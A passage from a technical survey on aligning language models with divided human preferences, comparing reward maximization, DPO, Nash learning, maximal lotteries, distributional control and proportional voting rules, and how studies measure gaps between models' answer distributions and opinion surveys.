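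For the 60–40 vote, the result depends on the threshold. If both answers pass it, each gets 50%, as they would after a 99–1 vote. If only A passes, A is its own anchor and no reward changes, so A gets 98.3% at β = 0.1 with an even reference. No threshold gives A 60%. The target is also flat across individual texts rather than views, so three phrasings of A and one of B would give view A 75%.

The same cancellation could produce proportional output. If each reward were β · (r(y) − log π_ref(y)), the KL optimum would be the preference-matching policy. MARA uses a flat target instead, which is sensible when the reward measures whether an answer is correct or good enough. But a flat target discards the vote margin, which a proportional policy needs.

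MARA needs no data beyond the rewards and the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. With the standard penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative requests, using the top part of each batch's scores as the threshold. On a reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA also scored higher on two of three diversity measures.

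The gains were smaller in drug discovery, where the aim is to find many different promising molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules above the lower quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. None of these tests required the model to represent people who disagreed.

### Stating the shares directly

A developer who knows that 60% of people hold view A can skip rewards and train the model to express A in 60% of its answers. Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman introduced this approach, distributional control, in 2021. The developer states what share of the model's texts should have some property, and training moves the model toward the distribution that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the reference model.

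If the reference model expresses view A 90% of the time and view B 10%, the closest distribution to it with a 60/40 split multiplies the probability of every A text by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and of every B text by 0.4/0.1 = 4. The relative probabilities of texts expressing the same view do not change, so the texts stay fluent, and the number of ways to phrase a view does not affect its share. The same correction would reconcile preference matching with the reference model's habits of phrasing.

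The approach needs a target share for every question and a classifier that recognizes each view. Surveys supply such shares for a few thousand questions at most, while users can ask anything. Rare views are again difficult, because training can increase the weight of a B text only if the policy sometimes produces one.

In 2023, Dongyoung Go and co-authors extended the training method to the whole family of f-divergences. More recent work in this line deals mostly with tasks that have checkable answers. For these tasks, Dymetman takes the natural target to be the "filtered model", which is the reference model with every invalid answer removed. KL-penalized training approaches this target as β shrinks, but one cannot minimize KL(π ‖ target) directly, because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives an invalid answer. The reversed divergence, KL(target ‖ π), stays finite and penalizes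 a policy for missing valid answers.

The filtered model would not reproduce the proportions of a vote, because it keeps the reference model's ratio between valid answers. The original version of distributional control could replace that ratio with one chosen by the developer.

### Choosing a belief before writing

*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also uses stated shares. Its method, group distributional preference optimization, trains the model to output a token for a belief, such as "very bad job", and then write a text that expresses that belief. One part of the loss fits the probabilities of the belief tokens to the population's shares, and the other applies DPO to the text, given the belief.

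For the 60–40 vote, the token for A should get 60% and the token for B 40%. The KL coefficient β affects only how the model writes once it has chosen a belief, so a small β no longer removes B. The number of phrasings doesn't affect the split either.

Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn international survey questions into short dialogues, and took the target shares from respondents in three countries. They measured the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's belief probabilities and the survey's, where zero is a perfect match. The results for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, were:

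| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Group distributional preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

On a 60–40 question, a distance of 0.35 would mean the model gives A about 98% of the time, and 0.068 would mean about 69% (using natural logarithms). DPO moved the model well away from the population, and the new method brought it closer than supervised fine-tuning had.

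These figures measure the belief token, not the text that follows. In a check by GPT-4o, only 58% of the texts for the United States expressed the announced belief, compared with 47% for DPO. Users read the text, so the distribution of views they saw may have been much further from the survey's than the tokens' distribution was. Larger models would probably follow the token more reliably.

The method also needs a belief label for every training answer, which ordinary preference data don't include. Yao and colleagues suggest that software could infer the labels. They note that each population needs its own model.

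### Keeping several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several weighted reward models instead of a single score. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model and can draw one at random, according to the weights, whenever a user asks something.

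Two reward models are enough for the 60–40 vote, one with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores B higher. A small β is then harmless or even helpful, because if each policy collapses onto the answer its reward model scores higher, users get A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Drawing a policy at random also handles the three-answer example correctly. Everyone prefers B to C, and A beats each of the others 55% of the time. These shares are only possible if 55% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The method therefore gives A 55% of the time, B 45% and C never, whereas preference matching with a single fitted score gave A 33%, B 55% and C 12%.

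Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that an average squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε models. Their practical procedure adds one model at a time, fits it to the error left by the earlier models, and then readjusts all the weights. It works without a record of who cast which vote, but it requires several votes on each comparison, which most training sets lack.

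Halpern and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets, one of which used simulated annotators, with an average of 3.5 to 10 annotators per comparison. Sets of two to four reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, often had a lower calibration error than any single ranking could achieve. On a 60–40 pair, a single ranking has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16. This is a lenient comparison, because a Bradley–Terry score read as a probability can also predict 60% and have no error on that pair. The advantage of several rewards should appear in the trained policies, but Halpern and colleagues did not train any. They had the reward models rank 100 texts for each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

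Each reward model needs its own policy, so adding reward models means training more policies. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population much more than the best one does, worsens calibration by only a limited amount. They intend this as protection against extreme views, but it can also remove ordinary minorities. If a population splits 95–5 on every question, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random person 5% of the time and the minority's disagrees 95% of the time. A cut-off at five times the lowest rate would remove the minority's model.

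Pairwise votes also don't always determine what the random draw should produce. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits 50–50. A set of policies that splits its weight equally between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A is perfectly calibrated, and none of its policies ranks B first. A set that splits its weight equally between B > A > C and C > A > B is also perfectly calibrated, but none of its policies ranks A first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require asking people for rankings or for the best of several answers.

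## Language model policies as lotteries in social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. Drawing one of several policies at random is an old idea in the field, and theorists call a probability distribution over options a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that training on people's votes turns their preferences into such a distribution for every prompt, so a language model policy is a lottery over answers. Theorems about lotteries therefore apply to language models, and some directly concern whether a policy can reproduce a 60–40 split in preferences.

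### Random dictatorship

The simplest lottery that reproduces the split is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and gives that person's first choice. Each answer's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. If people split 60–40 between two answers, the policy gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time. In the three-answer example, it gives A 55% of the time, B 45% of the time, and never gives C.

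Random dictatorship also gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. If the draw picks you, you get whatever you named, and if it picks someone else, what you said makes no difference. Theorists call such a rule strategy-proof. In 1977, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof lottery that never gives an option everyone ranks below some other option. (The theorem allows the draw to favour some people over others.)

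The condition about options that everyone ranks lower is essential. Suppose we draw two answers at random, then draw one person and give whichever of the two that person prefers. This lottery is also strategy-proof, turns a 60–40 vote into a 60–40 policy, and needs only pairwise votes. But in the three-answer example it gives A 37% of the time, B 48% and C 15%, even though everyone prefers B to C.

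Random dictatorship avoids this, but it ignores everything below people's first choices. If 100 people have 100 different favourites and all rank the same answer second, that answer never appears.

### Maximal lotteries

Another approach is to hold a majority vote between lotteries. The margin of one answer over another is its preference share minus the other's, so if A beats B 60–40, A has a margin of 0.2 over B. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each and average the margin over many draws. A maximal lottery has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, and it is unique unless the votes contain certain ties.

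If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it every time, because any lottery that sometimes gives another answer has a negative average margin against the winner. In the three-answer example, A beats each of the other two 55–45, so the maximal lottery always gives A.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compared nine voting rules as ways of ranking AI systems, with each test task acting as a voter. Only maximal lotteries had all three of the properties they considered most relevant:

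- The rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.
- If two separate groups of voters agree on a result, merging the groups does not change it.
- Adding a copy of an option does not change the result.

Any rule with both of the first two properties must involve chance. Maximal lotteries also take fairly little computation for a short list of options, and they need only pairwise votes, which developers usually collect. *Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showing that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets a probabilistic version of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had proved that no ordinary voting rule can meet all of the original conditions.

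Resistance to copies would be valuable for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. But Halpern and colleagues caution that this resistance applies only to exact copies. Suppose A beats B 50.1–49.9, so the maximal lottery always gives A. Now add a slightly better wording of B that beats both A and the old wording 50.1–49.9. The new wording is the Condorcet winner, so the lottery switches completely from A's view to B's.

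### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed a training method called Nash learning from human feedback, which turns out to aim at a maximal lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the preference share between them. Two policies then play a game in which each gives an answer. The first policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer, and the second policy tries to make that share as small as possible. Training looks for the policy π with the best worst-case payoff:

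max over π, min over π′, of the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither policy can gain by changing. A preference share of s corresponds to a margin of 2s − 1, so the policy with the best worst-case share also has the best worst-case margin. This makes it a maximal lottery. *Jackpot!* shows that this still holds if some voters have no preference, provided they choose at random. In practice, developers train the policy against answers from its own current or earlier versions.

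Nash learning never compresses the votes into one score per answer, so one might expect it to preserve a divided vote. It does not. Let q and q′ be the probabilities with which the two policies give A. For a 60–40 vote, the first policy's payoff is

0.5 + 0.1 · (q − q′).

This increases with q no matter what the opponent does, so the best policy always gives A. The same is true for a 51–49 vote, where the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

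In the three-answer example, Nash learning gives A, while maximizing the fitted reward gives B. The two methods agree whenever the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, because the answer with the highest reward then beats every other answer, making it the Condorcet winner. Nash learning therefore picks the majority's favourite in cases where maximizing a single score does not, but it does not improve the outcome for the minority.

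Developers usually add a KL penalty here too, which makes the result less extreme, as it does in ordinary training. With two answers, the best policy is the same as under IPO with evenly sampled comparisons, so with the 60–40 vote, an even reference and β = 0.1, A gets 73%. In the three-answer example, the same β and an even reference give A 55%, B 41% and C 4%. These figures are close to the first-choice shares only by coincidence, since A gets about 99% at β = 0.01.

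### When Nash learning gives more than one answer

Without a penalty, and barring exact ties, Nash learning mixes answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. A policy can always get a payoff of 0.5 by matching its opponent. If it always gave an answer that another answer beats, an opponent could always give that other answer and push the policy's payoff below 0.5.

A Condorcet winner can be missing even though each person has a consistent ranking. Take these 100 people:

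| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B 65–35, B beats C 75–25 and C beats A 60–40, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

To find the maximal lottery, we look for probabilities that leave the opponent with nothing to exploit, meaning an average margin of zero against each answer:

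- against A: 0.2 · π(C) − 0.3 · π(B) = 0
- against B: 0.3 · π(A) − 0.5 · π(C) = 0
- against C: 0.5 · π(B) − 0.2 · π(A) = 0

The maximal lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Random dictatorship would pick A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. The maximal lottery picks C more often than B, although fewer people rank C first, because each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Reward maximization would always pick B, which has the highest Borda score.

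These probabilities can also move in the wrong direction. If ten of the 25 people in the last row moved A from second place to third, A's margin over B would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, but A's probability would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

*Jackpot!* tested Nash learning on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 2,048 simulated votes about red, green and blue. When three in five people ranked blue first, Nash learning, unlike standard RLHF, almost always gave blue, whether or not green was an option. In a symmetric cycle, where each colour was the favourite of a third of people, Nash learning gave each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF settled on green, even though it was no more popular than the others.

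Nash learning is not proportional in general, although the maximal lottery coincides with random dictatorship in the symmetric case. Nash learning mixes answers when majorities are circular, and most divided votes contain no circular majority. Two answers can never form a cycle, and even if everyone ranked three answers at random, a large population would lack a Condorcet winner only about 9% of the time.

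Nash learning can also leave out some of the answers in a cycle. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. Chen and colleagues note that Nash learning is guaranteed to give only answers from this set, but not to give all of them.

### Changing the payoff of the game

A developer could replace the preference share s with some other payoff Ψ(s). Shi and colleagues showed that a payoff always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(s) is at least Ψ(½) for every share above one half and less than Ψ(½) for every share below it. This condition is weak, since the payoff does not have to increase steadily with the share.

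They present this as a form of robustness, because a preference model that estimates a 60% share as 90% still leads to the same policy, provided it gets every majority right. But this also means that the policy carries no information about the size of the majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, a 51–49 vote and a 99–1 vote have the same outcome under every payoff of this kind.

The log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), is one payoff that meets the condition. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, it equals r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's answer does not affect which policy is best, and the game reduces to reward maximization.

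Could an unusual payoff make the 60–40 policy the equilibrium? With two answers, yes. Let the first policy score 1 when both policies give the same answer, −2/3 when it gives A against B, and −3/2 when it gives B against A. A policy that gives A 60% of the time then has an average score of

0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 3/2 = 0 against A, and −0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1 = 0 against B.

The first policy scores higher when it gives the same answer as its opponent, and the opponent scores higher when it gives a different one. Any policy other than 60–40 has a negative average score against one of the two answers, so 60–40 is the only equilibrium.

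Shi and colleagues prove that no such payoff works for every number of answers. Their theorem concerns any target policy π* that gives each of n answers a positive probability. They make two assumptions about which payoffs a developer could realistically build. First, the payoff is the same constant c whenever both policies give the same answer. Second, when the policies give different answers i and j, the payoff is f(x), where x is the ratio π*(i)/π*(j) of their target probabilities and f is a smooth function that does not depend on n or on the target. Under Bradley–Terry, the matching policy's ratio x equals the odds of the vote, so the theorem covers every smooth payoff based on preference shares.

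The proof is by contradiction:

1. If π* is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every answer the opponent could give.
2. This must hold for every possible target, so it must survive moving a little probability from one answer to another. With five or more answers, comparing the condition before and after the move shows that f(x) + x · f′(x) is constant. That expression is the slope of x · f(x), so f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b.
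3. With this f, the average payoff against answer j is b + (c + (n − 1) · a − b) · π*(j). It is the same for every j only if b = c + (n − 1) · a.
4. Since a, b and c may not depend on n, a must be zero and b must equal c. But then every pair of answers has the same payoff, every policy is an equilibrium, and π* is not the only one.

The two-answer game above is an exception because its payoffs were built for n = 2. A similar game exists for any n, in which a pair of answers i and j scores n − 1 if they match and −π*(j)/π*(i) otherwise. For a language model, n would be the number of texts it could write, which is extremely large and has no clear value.

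The theorem limits what the payoff alone can achieve. It does not settle what happens if f is continuous but not smooth, or if the game includes a regularizer. Under Bradley–Terry, the entropy bonus of Xiao and colleagues is one regularizer that solves the problem. If the payoff is the log-odds and each policy also receives its own entropy as a bonus, with a coefficient of 1, each policy maximizes reward plus entropy, and the equilibrium is the preference-matching policy.

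### What pairwise votes reveal about first choices

Random dictatorship needs to know people's first choices, which most training data do not record. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, asked how close a method can come to it with pairwise votes alone. They start with an example of two populations that no such method can tell apart:

| Population | Rankings | Random dictatorship gives |
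|---|---|---|
| 1 | A third each rank A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B | 33% A, 33% B, 33% C |
| 2 | Two thirds rank A > B > C, one third ranks C > B > A | 67% A, 0% B, 33% C |

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. Any method that uses only these pairwise votes must therefore produce the same policy for both populations, and that policy cannot match the first-choice shares of both.

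Kim and colleagues therefore look for partial proportionality. They divide each answer's probability by its first-choice share and call the lowest of these ratios α. A policy with α = 1 is perfectly proportional, and one with α = 0.5 gives every answer a probability of at least half its first-choice share. A policy that gives zero probability to an answer somebody ranks first has α = 0.

A method that always chooses a Condorcet winner cannot also be proportional, as the 60–40 vote shows. A is the Condorcet winner, so the method must choose A every time. B then has a probability of 0 despite a first-choice share of 40%, so α = 0. The conflict therefore remains even if proportionality is weakened to require only a very small positive α.

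There is also a limit to the proportionality that any method can guarantee from pairwise votes. Suppose there are M answers and every pair splits 50–50. Any policy must give at least one answer a probability of at most 1/M. The votes are consistent with half the population ranking that answer first and the other half ranking it last. In that case, the ratio of the answer's probability to its share of first-place rankings is at most (1/M)/(1/2) = 2/M. With ten answers, no method can guarantee every answer more than 20% of its proportional share.

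This is a worst case, and real votes are usually more informative. But if every possible text counted as a separate answer, M would be so large that the guarantee would be useless. Grouping texts into a manageable number of views therefore seems unavoidable.

### Weighting each answer by its worst pairwise share

Kim and colleagues' own rule rests on a simple observation. Anyone who ranks an answer first will vote for it against every other answer. An answer's first-choice share therefore cannot exceed its preference share against any rival, including the strongest one. Let u(y) be the lowest preference share that y gets against any other answer. The rule gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit:

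π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), summed over all answers z.

With a 60–40 vote, the worst shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy is 60–40. In the three-answer example, A's worst share is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. C's is 0 because nobody prefers it to B, so the policy is 55–45–0, as under random dictatorship.

The match is exact because the worst shares add up to 1. First-choice shares also add up to 1, and none can exceed its limit, so each must equal its limit. If the limits add up to more than 1, some uncertainty remains, and every answer's ratio is at least

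1 / Σ u(z).

A developer can compute this number from the votes and so knows in advance how far the policy could fall short. For the two populations with identical votes, the worst shares are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, which add up to 4/3. The rule gives 50% A, 25% B and 25% C and guarantees α ≥ 0.75, and both populations get exactly 0.75. This policy has the best worst case of any policy that has to work for every set of first-choice shares within the limits.

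The guarantee sets a minimum for each answer but no maximum. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank A first, 10% rank B first and 60% rank C first. The worst shares of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule chooses B 31% of the time, about three times its first-choice share. It chooses A 23% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

The rule also favours views that can be phrased in more ways. Suppose view A beats view B 60–40, and A has three phrasings while B has one. Each phrasing of A has a worst share of 0.5, from its ties with the other two, and B has a worst share of 0.4. The rule then selects view A 1.5/1.9, or 79%, of the time, nearly as often as preference matching did (82%). Random dictatorship would keep view A at 60% however many phrasings it had, since each person still has only one favourite.

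### Limiting the gains from misreporting

The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, whereas maximal lotteries do not. Suppose that out of every 12 people, five favour A, three favour B and four favour C, and each group is evenly divided about the other two answers. A beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery always gives A. If all of C's supporters claim to prefer B to A, then B beats A and the majorities form a cycle. The lottery becomes 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. C's supporters, a third of the population, have raised the probability of their favourite from 0 to 50%, and that probability approaches 100% as the three groups get closer to equal in size.

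Under the worst-share rule, a group that makes up a fraction w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the favourite's worst share when everyone votes honestly. In the three-answer example, this limit is 55% for A and 45% for B, so neither group can gain by voting dishonestly. In general the limit is at most (1 + w)/2, which is a weak guarantee against small groups because it would allow a 10% minority to reach 55%.

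Some developers may want to favour the majority more strongly without dropping the minority. Kim and colleagues let them do this by multiplying each u(y) by exp(κ · u(y)) before rescaling. (They write β for κ, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) At κ = 0 this is the original rule. At κ = 10, a 60–40 vote for A gives A a probability of 92%. As κ grows without limit, the policy always gives the answer with the highest worst share, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

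### Tests on films, colours and styles

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise votes from those rankings. The win rate is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the method's film to one picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 77.8% | 0 |
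| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Worst-share rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The most under-represented film got about half its proper share, well above 0.1, the most any method can guarantee with 20 answers. The worst shares averaged 0.19, so they added up to about 3.8, and the guarantee computed from the votes was about 0.26. Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points, but win rate measures majority support, so it penalizes any policy that sometimes gives a minority's favourite. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward maximization and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under the worst-share rule with κ = 1, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

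The other tests involved fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The training has two stages because a developer cannot compare each answer with every rival. The first teaches the model to identify an answer's strongest rival, which provides an estimate of u. The second teaches the policy to follow the resulting probabilities. The method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

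In the first test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the model learned from 10,000 of their pairwise votes. The win rate here compares the fine-tuned model with the original model.

| Training | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-share rule, κ = 0 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
| κ = 0.0001 | 68.8% | 0.024 |
| κ = 0.01 | 69.6% | 0.018 |
| κ = 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| DPO | 85.7% | 0.0000 |

Kim and colleagues read this as evidence that κ controls the trade-off between winning and proportionality. The trend is in the right direction, but the formula cannot explain its size. Changing κ from 0 to 0.0001 alters the target probabilities by at most 0.01%, yet α fell by almost three quarters. Under the formula, α at κ = 1 should still be at least 37% of its original value, but it fell to 0.3%. Something in the training must have caused most of the difference.

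Even the best result, the trained model's α of 0.088, is worse than choosing at random. A model that named one of the ten colours at random would give each a probability of 10%, and since no first-choice share can exceed 100%, its α would be at least 0.1.

The last tests used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one test, one group wanted answers for an elementary school student and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. In the second, one group wanted a friendly tone and the other an unfriendly one. With only two kinds of answer, the ideal policy under the rule is exactly 80–20 and α is 1. The trained models reached an α of 0.14 on expertise and 0.50 on tone, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DPO. If the minority's answers were the under-represented ones, they made up about 3% of the output on expertise and 10% on tone, instead of 20%. Kim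 and colleagues attribute the weak effect of κ in these tests largely to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers. They describe the experiments as initial evidence.

The rule is therefore much better supported for turning a table of votes into probabilities than for training a language model.

### Five rules for the three-answer example

The three-answer example separates rules that a 60–40 vote cannot. With two answers, preference matching, random dictatorship and the worst-share rule all give 60–40, and reward maximization and Nash learning both give A every time. With three, when 55% of people rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A, the results without a KL penalty are:

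| Rule | A | B | C | Votes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 0% | 100% | 0% | Pairwise |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | 100% | 0% | 0% | Pairwise |
| Preference matching | 33% | 55% | 12% | Pairwise |
| Random dictatorship | 55% | 45% | 0% | First choices |
| Worst-share rule | 55% | 45% | 0% | Pairwise |

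## Measuring how far trained models depart from population opinion

With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the ideal policy turns a 60–40 vote into about 98–2. Slocum and colleagues expect ordinary RLHF and DPO models to favor the majority answer this strongly, but real training stops short of the ideal, so researchers have to measure what trained models do. They take the population's shares from opinion surveys and compare them with the model's distribution over the same answers. The result depends on how they obtain the model's distribution and how they measure its distance from the population's.

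### Measures of distance

Let P be the population's distribution and Q the model's. The simplest measure is total variation:

½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all answers y.

If a population splits 60–40 between two answers and a model splits 98–2, the total variation distance between them is ½ · (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38. To match the population, the model would have to change 38 of every 100 answers.

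The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move, which matters when the options have an order. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option and one that always picks the fourth both have a total variation of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. With only two options the two measures are equal, so the 98–2 model again gets 0.38.

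The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even if the model never gives an answer that some people choose. In the example, the average of the two distributions, M, is 79–21, and the divergence is 0.128 using natural logarithms. Many studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.36 here.

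None of these measures records the direction of an error. Against the same 60–40 population, they give:

| Model's probability of A | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 22% | 0.38 | 0.28 |

A model that reverses the majority can be closer to population opinion than one that exaggerates it, and an uninformed guess of an even split is then closer than either. A large distance is therefore evidence of preference collapse only if the model leans the same way as the people whose votes trained it.

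### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The most common method uses token probabilities. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, reads the probability of each option's letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling can mislead when the model would normally start its reply with a word, because the letters then have very little total probability. For example, probabilities of 0.98% and 0.02% become 98% and 2%.

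Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers. A handful of draws gives only a rough estimate. Five draws are unanimous 9% of the time from a 60–40 policy and 90% of the time from a 98–2 policy. Some researchers instead ask the model for 30 answers in one reply. Each answer can then depend on the earlier ones, so a model whose first answer is always A could still produce a balanced list.

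Researchers can also ask the model to estimate what percentage of a population would give each answer to a question. This measures what the model can report about people, which may have little to do with how it answers when asked the question directly.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities were far from the bias in the prompt, while their 30-flip sequences and stated percentages were much closer, so results can differ greatly between methods. Token probabilities can also be too sharp when people don't disagree, as with the coin.

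The gap persists in newer models. In *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), three open models predicted how people in 66 countries and regions would answer the World Values Survey. The study measured the predictions in two ways, from the percentages the models stated and from their token probabilities. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly more spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. The top answers from both methods were about equally close to people's top answers, so the methods differed mainly in spread.

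A model that gives nearly even percentages can also score well just because a population's opinion is evenly spread. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not told to imitate any country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its percentages among the 66 countries. Liu, Kaneko and Chu attribute this to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly spread.

The researchers tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4.1's token probabilities had a total variation from survey answers of 0.55 on contentious American questions and 0.48 on international ones, as calculated from their combined scores. The researchers propose mixing a model's token probabilities with the percentages it states. Compared with the stated percentages alone, the mixture raised average agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it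 also raised average total variation from people's answers from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture describes the model better but doesn't change the answers it gives users.

Preference collapse concerns the answers users receive, so token probabilities and repeated sampling are the more relevant evidence. But both are usually used to measure which letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question, and the model may respond differently to the same question when it writes a paragraph.

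### OpinionQA and the 99% claim

The study that set the pattern for this work is Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls and read the token probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Their alignment score is the average over questions of

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1),

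where N is the number of options. A 98–2 model facing a 60–40 public scores 0.62 if there are two options, but 0.87 if the two answers are neighbours on a scale of four. A score that looks high can therefore conceal a great deal of amplification.

*AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a news summary of the study, gives overall scores for similarity to public opinion. OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, scored 0.791, while text-davinci-003, also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.7. The least typical of 60 demographic groups scored 0.865 when compared with the whole public.

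The study's best-known finding is that a model put more than 99% of its probability on one option. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes this as newer models having more than 99% approval of President Joe Biden. But the study reports the pattern only for text-davinci-003, which gave one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions. The figure comes from token probabilities, with refusals and all other continuations removed, so it doesn't show that the model would have praised Biden in 99 out of 100 conversations.

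A small β would produce that sharpness. But Santurkar and colleagues found that the favoured options matched the most common views of liberals and moderates, which aren't always the public's. The model also dates from 2022.

### How much of the distance is excess sharpness

Meister and colleagues compared the reading methods on three datasets: OpinionQA, an international counterpart, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read each book in a set. The researchers asked models to answer as members of particular groups, then measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and those groups' real answers.

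| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Giving every option equal probability scored 0.36, so the token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess. The stated percentages did better than that, but not impressively. On the two datasets where crowdworkers also guessed the groups' answers, they scored 0.25 and GPT-4 scored 0.20.

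Adjusting the temperature is a rough way to separate excess sharpness from other errors. If the reference model gives every answer equal probability, a suitable temperature exactly reverses the sharpening that a small β causes. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to population opinion from 0.55 to 0.27. Most of that gain requires no information about opinion, since an extremely high temperature flattens any distribution and would reach 0.36. The rest shows that GPT-4's token probabilities contained information about which answers were more popular but were overconfident. For Llama 3 70B, the adjustment reached only 0.47. A high enough temperature would have done better, so this result reflects the chosen temperature more than the model.

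### Teaching models the survey shares

A little survey data might correct the problem if it were only miscalibration. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models and 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey on science and health. The researchers fitted a regression that converts each share a model produces into a corrected one. For example, a model might give 60% for an option that 25% of people chose, and 20% for one that 50% chose. The researchers fitted the regression to pairs like these, then used it to correct the model's output on new questions.

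The correction improved the alignment score in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3 points out of 100 on average. For the five main models, the average score rose from 64 to 85 when the researchers sampled answers repeatedly, and from 80 to 85 when they asked for percentages. Telling the model which demographic group to imitate helped much less consistently.

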